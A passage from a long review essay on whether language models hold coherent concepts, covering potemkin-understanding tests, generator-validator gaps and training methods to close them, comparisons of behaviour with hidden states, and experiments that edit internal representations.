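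The paper calls this a lower bound on the rate of potemkins. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection was wrong, and either mistake shows a misunderstanding. If it accepts a wrong answer, the test misses the error, so the true rate is at least as high as the measured one. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly wrote that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then rejected that answer.

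The reasoning depends on three assumptions that are unlikely to hold every time. One is that each question has one definite answer. But the models wrote the questions, and some call for explanations. The grading prompt requires answers to be "completely correct", including the reasoning, so a strict grader can reject a good explanation for leaving something out without misunderstanding anything.

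The test also assumes that the altered answers are wrong. The prompt asks for a subtle error, but a model can easily change a detail that doesn't matter. If the model then grades the altered answer as correct, the test counts this correct grade as a failure. Failing to insert an error might show a misunderstanding, or it might just be careless editing.

The last assumption is that every wrong grade comes from misunderstanding the concept. Arithmetic slips and overlooked details also produce wrong grades, and competent people would sometimes miss errors that were deliberately made subtle. Three models scored between 0.82 and 0.86, close to the 1 that a grader would get by accepting everything. One of them, Gemini 2.0, had an incoherence score of only 0.09, so its grades may reflect trouble spotting small errors more than conflicting notions of the concepts.

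Doubling is also a problem because the argument for a lower bound applies to the 31% of grades that were unexpected, not to twice that share. The doubled figure would estimate how often the model guessed if it either knew the answer or guessed at random. The 31% is better read as a rough measure of how unreliably these models grade their own work.

### Would people do better?

One objection to this approach is that people also recite definitions they can't apply. A student can memorise the definition of a mixed-strategy equilibrium and be unable to find one. If such students are common, a definition is not a keystone for people, and a model that defines an idea correctly and then misapplies it is failing as many people do. To address part of this objection, the researchers ran a simulation in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to pass the keystone. Models that passed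 this stricter test did only modestly better on ten further questions.

This reply shows that a few more correct answers don't guarantee good performance from a model. The researchers did not give the same tasks to a matched group of people, so it's unclear whether the same is true of people. Instead, they offer selected examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make. Some of these are persuasive, but selected examples can't show how often people would fail. Few people have heard of an anacoluthon (a sentence that breaks off and continues with a different grammatical structure), and those who can define it might still misclassify a quarter of the examples. Without human scores, the experiment shows that models misapply concepts they can define, but not that they do so in a way no person would.

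The rhyming case is different because GPT-4o may know what a rhyme is but be bad at producing one. It writes one token at a time, and tokens split words without regard to sound. By the time it reaches the end of a line, the earlier words may leave no good rhyme available. GPT-4o recognised the failure afterwards, which supports this reading, because a model with a wrong idea of rhyme should have approved its own lines. Many people who understand iambic pentameter write lines that don't scan, and notice when they read them back. The combination of answers that the paper considers impossible in a person is therefore fairly ordinary, although a person would usually fix such a short poem before showing it.

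Poor execution can't explain all the errors, because the models also misclassified over a quarter of the examples, and classifying doesn't require composing anything. The paper's strongest evidence is probably the classification of game theory examples, where the answers are clearest. The seven models misclassified about 21% of those on average, failing to apply definitions they had just given. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 9%, which suggests that such failures were already becoming less common in early 2025.

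### The generator-validator gap

Other researchers have studied the same kind of mismatch without bringing in definitions. The generator-validator gap is a disagreement between the answers a model produces and those it accepts when asked to judge them. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, measured it from the probabilities behind the answers. For a candidate answer $y$, such as "mammal" for poodle, they calculated two scores:

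$$\ell_G=\log\frac{P(y\mid\text{"A poodle is a kind of"})}{1-P(y\mid\text{"A poodle is a kind of"})}$$

$$\ell_V=\log\frac{P(\text{Yes}\mid\text{"Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?"})}{P(\text{No}\mid\text{"Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?"})}$$

One score measures how strongly the model tends to produce an answer, and the other measures how strongly it endorses that answer. The gap is small if the two scores correlate well across many items and candidate answers, including wrong ones.

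Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, answered yes when asked whether poodles are mammals, but "mammal" was a comparatively unlikely continuation of "Poodles are a kind of". "Fruit" was the most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of", yet the model answered no when asked whether olives are fruit. The poodle case hardly looks inconsistent, since most people would complete the sentence with "dog" and still agree that poodles are mammals. The olive case is more troubling, although plenty of people would hesitate over that question too.

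For categories like these, the correlation was 0.76 over all pairs, 0.55 over the true pairs and 0.45 over the false ones. Much of the overall agreement therefore came from distinguishing true pairs from false ones, just as the split between tools and reptiles can account for most of the agreement between two similarity structures.

RankAlign is also the name of a training method for closing the gap. It takes two pairs of an item and an answer, sees which answer the model is more likely to produce, and adjusts the model until it is also more likely to say yes to that one. The loss for each comparison is

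$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log P(\text{Yes}\mid\text{preferred})-\log P(\text{Yes}\mid\text{other})]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Across tasks and models, the training raised the overall correlation by an average of 0.318. For Gemma's categories, it rose to 0.94, and to nearly 0.9 among true pairs and among false pairs. The improvement carried over to words and tasks that were not in the training data. If a short course of training on other words can bring two tasks into line, the model probably already had much of the relevant information and used it differently in each task. The evidence for this is only indirect, because training can also add structure that wasn't there before.

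Closing the gap between a model's answers and its judgements can also make its answers worse. On a task about which words could replace another word in a sentence, the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.77, but the model almost stopped producing acceptable replacements. The average of 1 divided by an acceptable word's rank fell from 0.179 to 0.0002, which corresponds to a typical rank in the thousands. Its yes-or-no judgements stayed about as accurate as before. A higher correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that a model understands words better.

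### How much of the gap is just word frequency?

Almost anyone asked for an example of a noble gas will say helium or neon before oganesson, even if they know that all three are correct. A consistent speaker should therefore not produce answers in proportion to how strongly they endorse them. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked out how producing an answer should relate to endorsing it for an ideal agent.

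The agent is unsure which answers are valid, so it assigns a probability to each possible list of valid answers. It endorses an answer $y$ with probability $p_V$, the total probability of the lists that include $y$. To produce an answer, it picks a list according to these probabilities and then picks an answer from that list, so it produces $y$ with probability $p_G$. When asked for a wrong answer, it picks one that is not on the list, and produces $y$ with probability $p_{G'}$.

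On average, the agent's chance of choosing $y$ when it is on the list is $p_G/p_V$. Its chance of choosing $y$ as a wrong answer when it is off the list is $p_{G'}/(1-p_V)$. Dividing one by the other and rearranging gives

$$\frac{p_V}{1-p_V}=\frac{p_G}{p_{G'}}\times r$$

where $r$ is the second of those chances divided by the first. Nobody can measure $r$ directly. The paper assumes it is about 1, on the grounds that a common word is more likely to come up whether someone wants a right answer or a wrong one. The assumption is stronger than it needs to be for comparing answers to a single question, because an $r$ that is the same for every answer changes neither their order nor the correlation.

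To illustrate the correction, suppose a model says "helium" 40% of the time when asked for a noble gas and 0.4% of the time when asked for something that isn't one. For "oganesson", the figures are 0.1% and 0.001%. The model is 400 times more likely to say helium than oganesson, but the ratio between the two prompts is 100 for both words. If $r$ is 1, a consistent model should endorse both as noble gases at odds of 100 to 1.

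Applying this kind of correction to an untrained model already removes part of the gap. On a task about examples of categories, such as naming a bird, the correlation for Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.32 to about 0.5. A simpler correction, based on how likely the text is without any prompt, raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.44 on instructions with checkable requirements, such as writing an email with at least ten placeholders. For computer code, the same correction lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22. So some of the inconsistency in earlier measurements came from a preference for common wording, but much of it remained.

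The paper's training method, FLORA, uses the corrected scores and adjusts the model's outputs to fit its judgements, whereas RankAlign does the reverse. On instructions, Gemma 2 9B reached a correlation of 0.63 with FLORA, compared with 0.36 for the best alternative. On code, Gemma 4 31B reached 0.76, compared with 0.49. FLORA did not make the models' yes-or-no judgements less accurate. RankAlign did slightly better on code for Qwen 3.5 9B, and its correlations were also slightly higher on examples of categories for both models tested. That task is the closest to a test of concepts, and both methods raised the correlation there from below 0.5 to roughly 0.7 or more.

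The tests compare a fixed set of candidate answers, many of which the model would rarely produce. They therefore show that a trained model ranks answers more consistently, but not that it gives better answers.

### Task demands

Hu and Frank (2024) describe the difference between producing an answer and choosing one as a gap in task demands, the difficulties that come from a test's form rather than from the knowledge it is meant to measure. To produce an answer, a model has to find it among everything it could write, while judging one usually means choosing between yes and no. Similarly, students in exams often recognise a name they couldn't have recalled. If a model fails the harder task and passes the easier one, the likeliest explanation is that it has some knowledge but not enough to pass both.

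Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. At some stages, they could verify a fact well above chance but almost never gave it as an answer. After further training on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the invented facts much faster than the ability to verify them. The gap between verifying and producing a fact could therefore open and close with the amount of training, without the model acquiring a second, conflicting version of the fact.

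Another of their results looks more like a real conflict. After the researchers trained the models on an altered version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but confirmed both the old version and the new one. The training text did not state that the old version was false, and in some cases both could be true, since one drug can cure two diseases. For facts with only one possible answer, though, the model would be endorsing a contradiction that could not be detected from the answers it gives.

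These experiments concern facts, and applying a concept to a new case also takes judgement. But a similar difference appears in the use of language. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (July 2026) reports that many models are much better at judging whether a remark is appropriate in context than at making appropriate remarks, and that the two abilities are only weakly related. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that as OpenAI's models improved from o3-mini to o3, their accuracy on hard exam questions rose faster in checking answers than in giving them. They also call this a generator-validator gap, but it is a difference in accuracy and can grow without a model becoming less consistent.

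Task demands explain why one task is harder than another. They can't easily explain why a model would produce "fruit" for olives and then deny that olives are fruit, because the model fails the easier task. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency*, point to a possible cause. Standard training adjusts each response separately, so it doesn't directly reward a model for giving compatible answers to related questions.

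### Results from newer models

The models in the original potemkin experiments all date from early 2025 or before. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports a larger set of self-consistency tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The tests covered 491 concepts drawn from exam questions and professional tasks. Across all the models, 94% of the examples a model generated were later judged by the same model to be examples, and 83% of its deliberate non-examples were judged to be non-examples. The average disagreement was about 11.5%, almost the same as the 11% that gave the overall incoherence score of 0.22 in the earlier test.

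Models may still have improved between the two tests, because the tests differed in difficulty. The newer one was harder in that it used different concepts and asked for examples that were not textbook ones, but easier in that it left out exam questions the model had answered incorrectly. Even so, the best models of late 2025 still gave inconsistent answers fairly often. The inconsistency wasn't mainly random. When the researchers repeated 200 of the tests five times each, an average of 92% of the runs gave the most common result for that test.

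GPT-4o was the least consistent model in the earlier test, but it came close to perfect agreement on several of the newer tests of examples and properties. The form of the questions could be one reason. In the earlier test, a consistent model had to say yes to its examples and no to its non-examples. The newer tests ask whether a non-example is an *invalid* example, so the consistent answer is yes. Yes is the consistent answer on ten of the twelve newer tests, so a model that always said yes would score perfectly on those ten. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that more work is needed to separate self-consistency from a tendency to agree. Until that work is done, GPT-4o's contrasting results are a reason not to treat either score as a measure of how coherent its concepts are.

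The paper's title refers to its finding that more self-consistent models repeated more medical mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig took 215 mistakes that clinicians had confirmed and measured how often each model repeated them in similar situations. After they adjusted for accuracy on medical exam questions, an increase of 0.1 in self-consistency (on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was associated with roughly 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. The result depends on differences among a handful of models, and within a single model, consistency didn't predict which concepts it would get wrong. Still, it fits the earlier pattern in which DeepSeek-R1 was self-consistent but often failed at editing. A model can look consistent because it applies the same wrong idea every time, or because it tends to approve whatever it has written.

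A 2026 model can still state a rule correctly and then lose part of it when rewriting it for use. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) had models work out the rules of imaginary worlds and then rewrite them in a form that someone could apply. Claude Opus 4.7 failed two of its five trials, both times because its rewrite dropped or distorted a rule it had first stated correctly. GPT-5.5 got the content right in all five trials but organised its rules poorly in three. Five trials per model are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

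## Agreement between what a model says and its internal representations

When two tasks give different similarity structures for the same person, a psychologist cannot directly check which one is closer to the person's concepts. A researcher with a language model's weights can compare the structure from each task with the model's hidden states. This matters for step 3 of the argument, because two tasks can disagree even when the model has only one structure, if one of them measures it badly.

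### Two tasks and 5,000 nouns

Schiekiera and colleagues made this comparison for eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model did forced choice and free association for the same 5,000 common English nouns, in about 17.5 million trials across all models. In forced choice, a model picked two words from each of 313 lists for every noun, a total of 626 choices. In free association, it gave five words per prompt, and the researchers repeated the prompt 126 times for every noun with random token selection, which produced 630 words. About 15% of the forced-choice answers broke the rules at first, such as by including an unlisted word, but repeated prompts reduced this to 4%.

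The researchers put the answers to each task in a table with a row for every cue and a column for every response. They then gave each response $r$ to a cue $c$ the weight

$$w(c,r)=\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{P(r\mid c)}{P(r)}\right)$$

so that words a model gives to everything count for little. If "nail" makes up 10% of the answers to "hammer" and 0.1% of all answers, its weight is log 100, or 4.6. A word that is no more common after "hammer" than elsewhere gets a weight of zero. The similarity of two nouns is the cosine between their rows.

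The researchers took hidden states from the four contexts described earlier: ordinary sentences, a question about the word's meaning, and the instructions for each task. At every layer, they subtracted the average hidden state of all the nouns, because what all words have in common would otherwise dominate the cosines. They then correlated the similarities from behaviour with those from the hidden states across 500,000 pairs of nouns.

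They also tested how well three other sources predicted the hidden-state similarities. FastText is an older system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, and BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. The "cross-model consensus" is the average hidden-state similarity in the other seven models. These are the mean correlations over all models, contexts and layers:

| Source of similarities | Correlation with hidden states | Shared variance |
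|---|---|---|
| consensus of the other models | 0.74 | 55% |
| forced choice | 0.43 | 18% |
| FastText | 0.20 | 4% |
| free association | 0.18 | 3% |
| BERT | 0.11 | 1% |

A model's forced choices reveal a fair amount about its internal similarities, while its free associations reveal slightly less than word vectors from an unrelated system do. The hidden states of other models reveal much more than the model's own forced choices or free associations. Schiekiera and colleagues write that forced choice recovers about 58% of the consensus's alignment. That figure is the ratio of the two correlations, and the ratio of the shared variances is only about a third.

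The researchers also tested whether behaviour adds anything to what the other sources provide. They fitted a regression to pairs made from 80% of the nouns and used it to predict similarities among the remaining 20%. The consensus, FastText and BERT together explained 56.9% of the variance on average. Adding forced choice raised this by 2.2 percentage points, and adding free association by 0.2. Most of what forced choice reveals about a model's hidden states is therefore common to all these models. The gain was sometimes much larger, such as 15.9 points for Gemma 2 9B with hidden states from ordinary sentences.

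A classifier using a noun's pattern of similarities from forced choices could identify which of the eight models produced it 99.96% of the time, compared with 58.7% for free association and 12.5% for guessing. Differences in the models' concepts could explain this, but so could each model's own habits of choosing when no word on the list fits the cue.

### Why free association does worse

Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap between the tasks to the sparseness of the free-association data. A model's 630 answers to a noun contained only about 22 different words on average, while its answers to all the nouns contained about 18,600. If every word were equally likely, two nouns would share an average of 0.03 words by chance. Real answers overlap more because some words are common, but most pairs of nouns still share few or no answers, so "hammer" will look about equally unrelated to "kiwi"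 and to "democracy".

Forced choice produces a much fuller table than free association. Each of the other nouns appears once among a cue's lists, so the 610 or so usable choices for a cue are all different words. Two nouns would share about 74 of them by chance, so the actual overlap can fall above or below that level. Forced choice also gives some information about distant relations, which free association rarely covers, because the model has to pick two words for "hammer" even from a list of fruit and musical instruments.

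The nearest neighbours support this account. For each noun, the researchers compared the five closest nouns in behaviour with the five closest in the hidden states. The overlap was 0.20 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association, compared with 0.001 expected by chance. So free association identifies a noun's nearest neighbours almost as well as forced choice does. With the 200 closest nouns, the overlap for forced choice rose to 0.29, but the overlap for free association was highest with five. Most random pairs of nouns are unrelated, so a correlation over random pairs mainly tests similarity between unrelated nouns, which free association misses.

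Compressing the free-association table into a few hundred dimensions, which lets related responses count as partial matches, also brought it closer to the hidden states, but the same treatment made little difference to forced choice. Compression added no new answers, so at least part of the gap between the two methods must come from the form of the data. Some of it may also come from what the prompts ask. The forced-choice prompt asks for words that are "most similar or closely related", while free association asks for whatever comes to mind, so "hammer" can prompt "nail" even though the two objects are not much alike.

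This weakness differs from the random error in Spearman's formula. Another 126 repetitions would probably produce mostly the same 22 words, so free association could have very high split-half reliability and still provide almost no information about unrelated pairs. Dividing by the square root of the reliabilities wouldn't reveal the problem. Step 2 of the argument therefore has to allow for repeatable but insensitive tasks as well as noisy ones.

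### The consequence for step 3

If the two tasks had only the hidden-state structure in common, their correlation with each other would be about 0.43 × 0.18, or 0.08, which is less than 1% shared variance. Someone who saw only the answers might conclude that the model has two unrelated arrangements of the same nouns, even though both tasks would be measuring the same arrangement, one of them poorly.

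GPT-3's ratings could have disagreed with its other answers for a similar reason. The scale labels may have mixed similarity with certainty, or the model may have had trouble with numerical scales. Gaps in the table can't be the cause, because a rating task covers every pair. OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights, so outside researchers can't compare its ratings and triplets with its hidden states. They could do this for any open model, and Schiekiera and colleagues suggest extending their method to rankings and triplets.

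A low correlation with the hidden states doesn't prove that a task is a poor instrument. Responses in free association, for example, might depend on information that the chosen hidden states don't capture. The sparse data make a poor instrument the more likely explanation here, but each task needs a separate argument.

### What a correlation of 0.43 leaves open

The forced choices leave more than four fifths of the variance in hidden-state similarity unexplained. Some of that variance may be unrelated to meaning, because hidden states also carry information about spelling and grammar, which a model needs for writing but not for choosing between "cat" and "banana". The consensus can pick up this information from other models, so its advantage over behaviour may partly reflect information that no similarity task should measure. The averages also include layers where the match is poor.

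The internal structure depends on how researchers extract it. Forced choice correlated at 0.35 with hidden states averaged over ordinary sentences and at 0.46 with those from either task's instructions. Even the consensus of other models correlated less with hidden states from ordinary sentences, at 0.57 instead of about 0.8. The best-matching layer also moved, from about 30% of the way through the network in prompts that focus on the word to about 72% in ordinary sentences. Averaging over 50 sentences mixes a word's senses and topics, which may explain the weaker match, but no single internal structure can serve as the correct answer. The forced-choice correlation also varied widely by model and context, from 0.08 for Qwen 2.5 7B with ordinary sentences to 0.55 for Gemma 2 9B with the forced-choice instructions.

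The results also cover only common English nouns, and lists of a different length might have given different forced choices. The larger problem, which Schiekiera and colleagues acknowledge, is that all of this evidence is correlational, so the two structures could match without either one producing the other.

### Asking for a judgement and reading probabilities

Researchers had earlier compared models' answers to prompts with another internal quantity, the probabilities a model assigns to text. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) distinguishes two ways to test whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects. One is to give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The other is to ask it which word is most likely to come next. A model that answered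 the question perfectly would produce the same probabilities both ways, but its training doesn't guarantee this.

Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models and three OpenAI models on four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible ending (an archer releases an arrow or an interview), judging whether a single sentence is good English, and choosing the better of two sentences. Reading the models' probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. Prompted answers also correlated less with these direct readings as the question moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that failure on a prompted question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. They suggest treating the probabilities as the model's competence and its answers to prompts as its performance, by analogy with people who know a grammatical rule and still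 make slips.

Two of the OpenAI models were text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, apparently the same releases that answered the questions about tools and reptiles. That gives some independent reason to distrust those models' answers to questions about words. But reading probabilities directly doesn't solve the problem for similarity, because no sentence's probability equals the similarity of a hammer and a saw. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) describes the same difficulty with pronouns. If "he" could refer to either John or Bill, its probability is a single number that doesn't show how the model interprets the pronoun, so the researcher has to ask the model.

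Later results show that prompting doesn't always understate a model's knowledge. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Models below 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers read the probabilities, as in the earlier study, but larger ones did better when prompted. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests the kind of inference by which people take "some" to mean "not all", also reports higher accuracy from prompts in nearly all cases.

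The two methods still agreed poorly in the grammar experiment. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A kappa this low is possible even when two methods usually give the same answer. If both picked the grammatical sentence in 90% of pairs, they would agree on 82% by chance alone, and a kappa of 0.25 would mean that they agreed on 86.5%. The low kappa does show that the methods tended to fail on different pairs.

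Song and colleagues also tested whether a model has special access to its own probabilities. A model's prompted answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model trained from a different random starting point. They conclude that a model has real knowledge of grammar that it can report, but that this is distinct from the knowledge it uses to produce sentences. Alternatively, prompted answers and sentence probabilities may reflect much the same knowledge, with different errors. Sentence probabilities also depend on how common the words are, so they are not a pure measure of grammar. A correlation between two outputs can't be used to tell which explanation is right, and the same problem arises when comparing forced choice with free association.

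### Changing the representation

Researchers can test whether several tasks use the same internal structure by editing that structure and seeing which answers change. If the tasks share it, the edit should shift all their answers in the predicted direction. If each task has its own structure, editing one should leave answers on the other tasks unchanged.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) gives a philosophical reason for such a test. A state can carry information that the rest of the system never uses, just as a realistic sculpture can be used only as a paperweight. On this account, a state represents something only if the system uses the information and the state helps produce behaviour.

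In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations, such as opposites and plurals, in four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each prompt gave example pairs, such as "hot" and "cold", and a new word for the model to pair in the same way. The prompts were open-ended in English, open-ended in another language, or multiple choice. The researchers then looked for the attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention within a layer) that mattered most.

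To find the attention heads that drive answers, they gave a model prompts with scrambled examples, replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. To find the heads that encode a relation regardless of format, they used representational similarity analysis. In all four models, no head ranked in the top five of both searches. Similarity analysis can therefore find an orderly, stable structure that contributes little to the behaviour being studied.

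Adding up the outputs of the driving heads gives a "function vector" for each relation. The vectors for the same relation in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal, meaning they had almost no direction in common. Adding the multiple-choice vector for opposites to Llama 3.1 70B's hidden state after "salty" raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points, because the answers in the multiple-choice prompts began with a bracketed letter. The vector from the heads that encode the relation instead raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points. But vectors from these heads were ineffective when the prompt didn't already contain examples of the relation.

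This is the best evidence so far that a model can represent something like a concept differently in different tasks. But it concerns relations that a model picks up from examples in the prompt, which are closer to instructions than to concepts of things. The same attention heads also drove the answers in different formats, even though the heads' outputs differed.

### One edit, several questions

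Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports an experiment much closer to the ideal test. The company gave Claude, its own model, four prompts that called for France's capital, language, continent and currency. The researchers then swapped "France" for "China" inside the network in the same way each time, and Claude answered "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". In another case, they gave it a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the network changed the answer from 8 to 6, although the prompt named neither animal.

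The technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, explains how the swap works. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate how a small change in a hidden state $h_\ell$ at position $t$ affects the final hidden states at that position and later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

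Combining $J_\ell$ with the weights that turn final hidden states into token scores gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the hidden state along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token at some point. To make the swap, the researchers measure how much of the "France" and "China" directions the hidden state contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the hidden state unchanged. The method covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and the paper calls it an imperfect tool.

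The edit did not affect every task. While Claude read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So several tasks that required reasoning about the language used one representation, while the well-practised skill of continuing a text relied on something else. Comparing only the continuation and the stated language would have made the edited model look incoherent.

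*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a similar result in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that also accepts images. The researchers asked different questions about the country suggested by a single picture, and changed Ireland to Tunisia in the model's internal representations. The same set of directions influenced the answers to different questions, and larger sets that included other forms of the words redirected most of the answers. A concept in this model evidently involves more than one direction.

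Anthropic argues that if Claude had separate representations of the country for different types of question, the edit could not have changed more than one answer. This doesn't follow, because the "France" direction is an average over a thousand varied prompts. It could combine several task-specific representations, and an edit along it would then change all of them at once. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) describes a stricter design that guards against this problem for computer code. To change which function a model writes in one programming language, the researchers calculate the edit entirely from other languages, so an edit that works can't depend on a representation specific to the language being tested.

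*iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and calculates a new edit for each prompt, by finding the small change to a hidden state that most raises the probability of the desired word. This controls a model effectively, but an edit fitted to each question could succeed even if the questions shared no representation.

A convincing test also needs controls to distinguish a coordinated change from general disruption. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), edits that moved Llama 3.1 8B from one category to another had a success score of 0.56, and random edits of the same size did much worse. But the category edits also caused errors in 21% of previously correct answers about a third category at the same level of the hierarchy, which should have been unaffected.

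### Changing what a thing is like

Swapping Claude's internal representation of France for that of China changes its answers to the matching facts about China. This supports the idea that Claude has a representation of a country that it can combine with different questions. It is weaker evidence about how Claude's facts about countries are connected, because replacing the word "France" with "China" in the prompts would also change all four answers, even in a system that stored capitals and currencies separately. The internal swap is a more demanding test than changing the prompts, as the unaffected Spanish text shows, but it still changes which country the model is answering about.

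A test of similarity structure would have to change an object's features without changing which object the model represents. In the invented feature table, the hammer and the saw have a cosine of 0.87. If an edit made a model treat the saw as having no handle, the cosine would fall to 0.67. The model should then leave the handle out when it lists the saw's features, rate the two tools as less similar, and pick the saw less often as the match for a hammer in close triplets. The researchers could calculate the edit from feature questions alone, then test it on ratings and triplets, which would have played no part in its design.

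Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, told four models that, for example, dogs are "daxable", and asked whether corgis are too. The models mostly extended the made-up property to members of the category and not to other things. But their tendency to say yes also correlated at 0.59 to 0.68 with similarities derived from people's odd-one-out choices. The researchers located the part of the hidden state responsible for these answers and found that it reflected both category membership and similarity. Editing a model's representation of a corgi to be less like those of other dogs might therefore also make the model less likely to say that corgis are daxable.

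Schiekiera and colleagues call for a test of this kind on forced choice and free association, but nobody appears to have published one for feature lists, triplets and ratings. If an edit stopped a model from listing the saw's handle but didn't change its ratings, even though the edit was strong enough to do so, that would be much better evidence for step 3 than any disagreement between the model's answers so far.

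## What stays the same inside a model when the context or the probe changes

To study a concept in a model's hidden states, a researcher has to choose a context for the word and a method for turning thousands of numbers into something interpretable. Interpretability methods are therefore elicitation tasks too, and they can give conflicting results just as triplets and ratings can. The match between forced choice and hidden states varied with the context used to produce the hidden states. If two methods find different structures inside the same model, the model may have two concepts of a saw, or the methods may capture different aspects of a single concept.

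### Inferring a concept from its description

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* used a reverse dictionary task, in which a model receives a description and supplies the word. Each prompt began with worked examples, each with a description, an arrow and the right word, and ended with a new description and an arrow. For "Earth's natural satellite", the model should answer "moon". The study took the model's hidden state at the last arrow, in the second-to-last layer, as its representation of the concept. Starting from a description avoids the ambiguity of words like "bat", which have several meanings.

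The main tests used 1,854 everyday objects. LLaMA3-70B gave the right word for about 80% of the descriptions after one example and about 89% after 24. The researchers then made a table of similarities between the concepts for each set of examples. The table from one example correlated at 0.800 with the table from 120 examples, and the table from 24 examples correlated at 0.970. After a couple of dozen examples, it made little difference which other concepts the examples covered.

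The examples probably help mainly by showing the model what the task is. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a description paired with a wrong label, such as a random string of letters, and then asked about the same description. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As the researchers added correct examples of other concepts, the model increasingly ignored the wrong label and gave the right word.

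The contexts all had the same format and used the same description for each concept, so although the paper calls the resulting structure context-independent, it doesn't show that a rating task or a story would produce the same structure. The hidden states also came from just before the model's answer, where two contexts that lead to the same word tend to produce similar states, whatever happened in earlier layers. The agreement between tables rose with the model's accuracy (rank correlation 0.976), which fits this explanation as well as it fits a stable conceptual structure. Broad categories such as animals and food may also account for much of the agreement.

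The fit to human judgements is better evidence that the structure concerns meaning. Similarities from the hidden states correlated at 0.776 with people's ratings of 999 word pairs, compared with 0.464 for FastText. They also predicted 52.4% of people's odd-one-out choices, a little over halfway from guessing (33.3%) to the limit of about 67.7% set by disagreement among people. The predictions were worst when people seemed to choose by colour or texture.

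To estimate ratings of a feature, such as the size of animals, the researchers drew a line between the hidden states for two extremes (a whale and an ant) and measured how far along it each animal fell. The median correlation with people's ratings was 0.817. But these hidden states came from prompts that asked for ratings, not from the reverse dictionary. The three successes show that a model can produce a suitable representation for each kind of judgement, but not that one representation serves all three. The researchers also acknowledge that models may not use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

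### Concepts as clouds and contexts as movements

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* covers more varied contexts. It treats a concept as a cloud of points, one for each context in which the word appears, and a context as something that moves the points. The researchers studied 23 models from six families, all trained only to predict text. Their neutral prompt was "Thinking of the following concept:" followed by a word. Five other prompts directed attention to the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. The displacement of a word $w$ in a context $\tau$ is

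$$\phi(w,\tau)=r(w,\tau)-r(w,\tau_0)$$

where $r$ is the hidden state at the word and $\tau_0$ is the neutral context.

A change of context moves the hidden states of different words differently. If it moved them all by the same amount in the same direction, the distances between them would stay the same. Across about 1,000 words, no single direction explained more than 15% of the variation in the displacements. Some of the variation was related to meaning. In the four models examined most closely, words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32), and concrete words kept closer to the average direction than abstract ones did (−0.21 to −0.41). These correlations are modest, so most of the movement depends on something else.

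Words also moved in similar ways in different models. The researchers tested this by setting aside a fifth of the words and predicting how each would move in a second model. For each word, they found the other words that moved most like it in Qwen2.5 7B, then averaged those words' displacements in the second model, weighting closer matches more heavily. The predictions were clearly better than chance in all three models they tried and fell to about chance when these weights were shuffled, so the variation between contexts is at least partly orderly.

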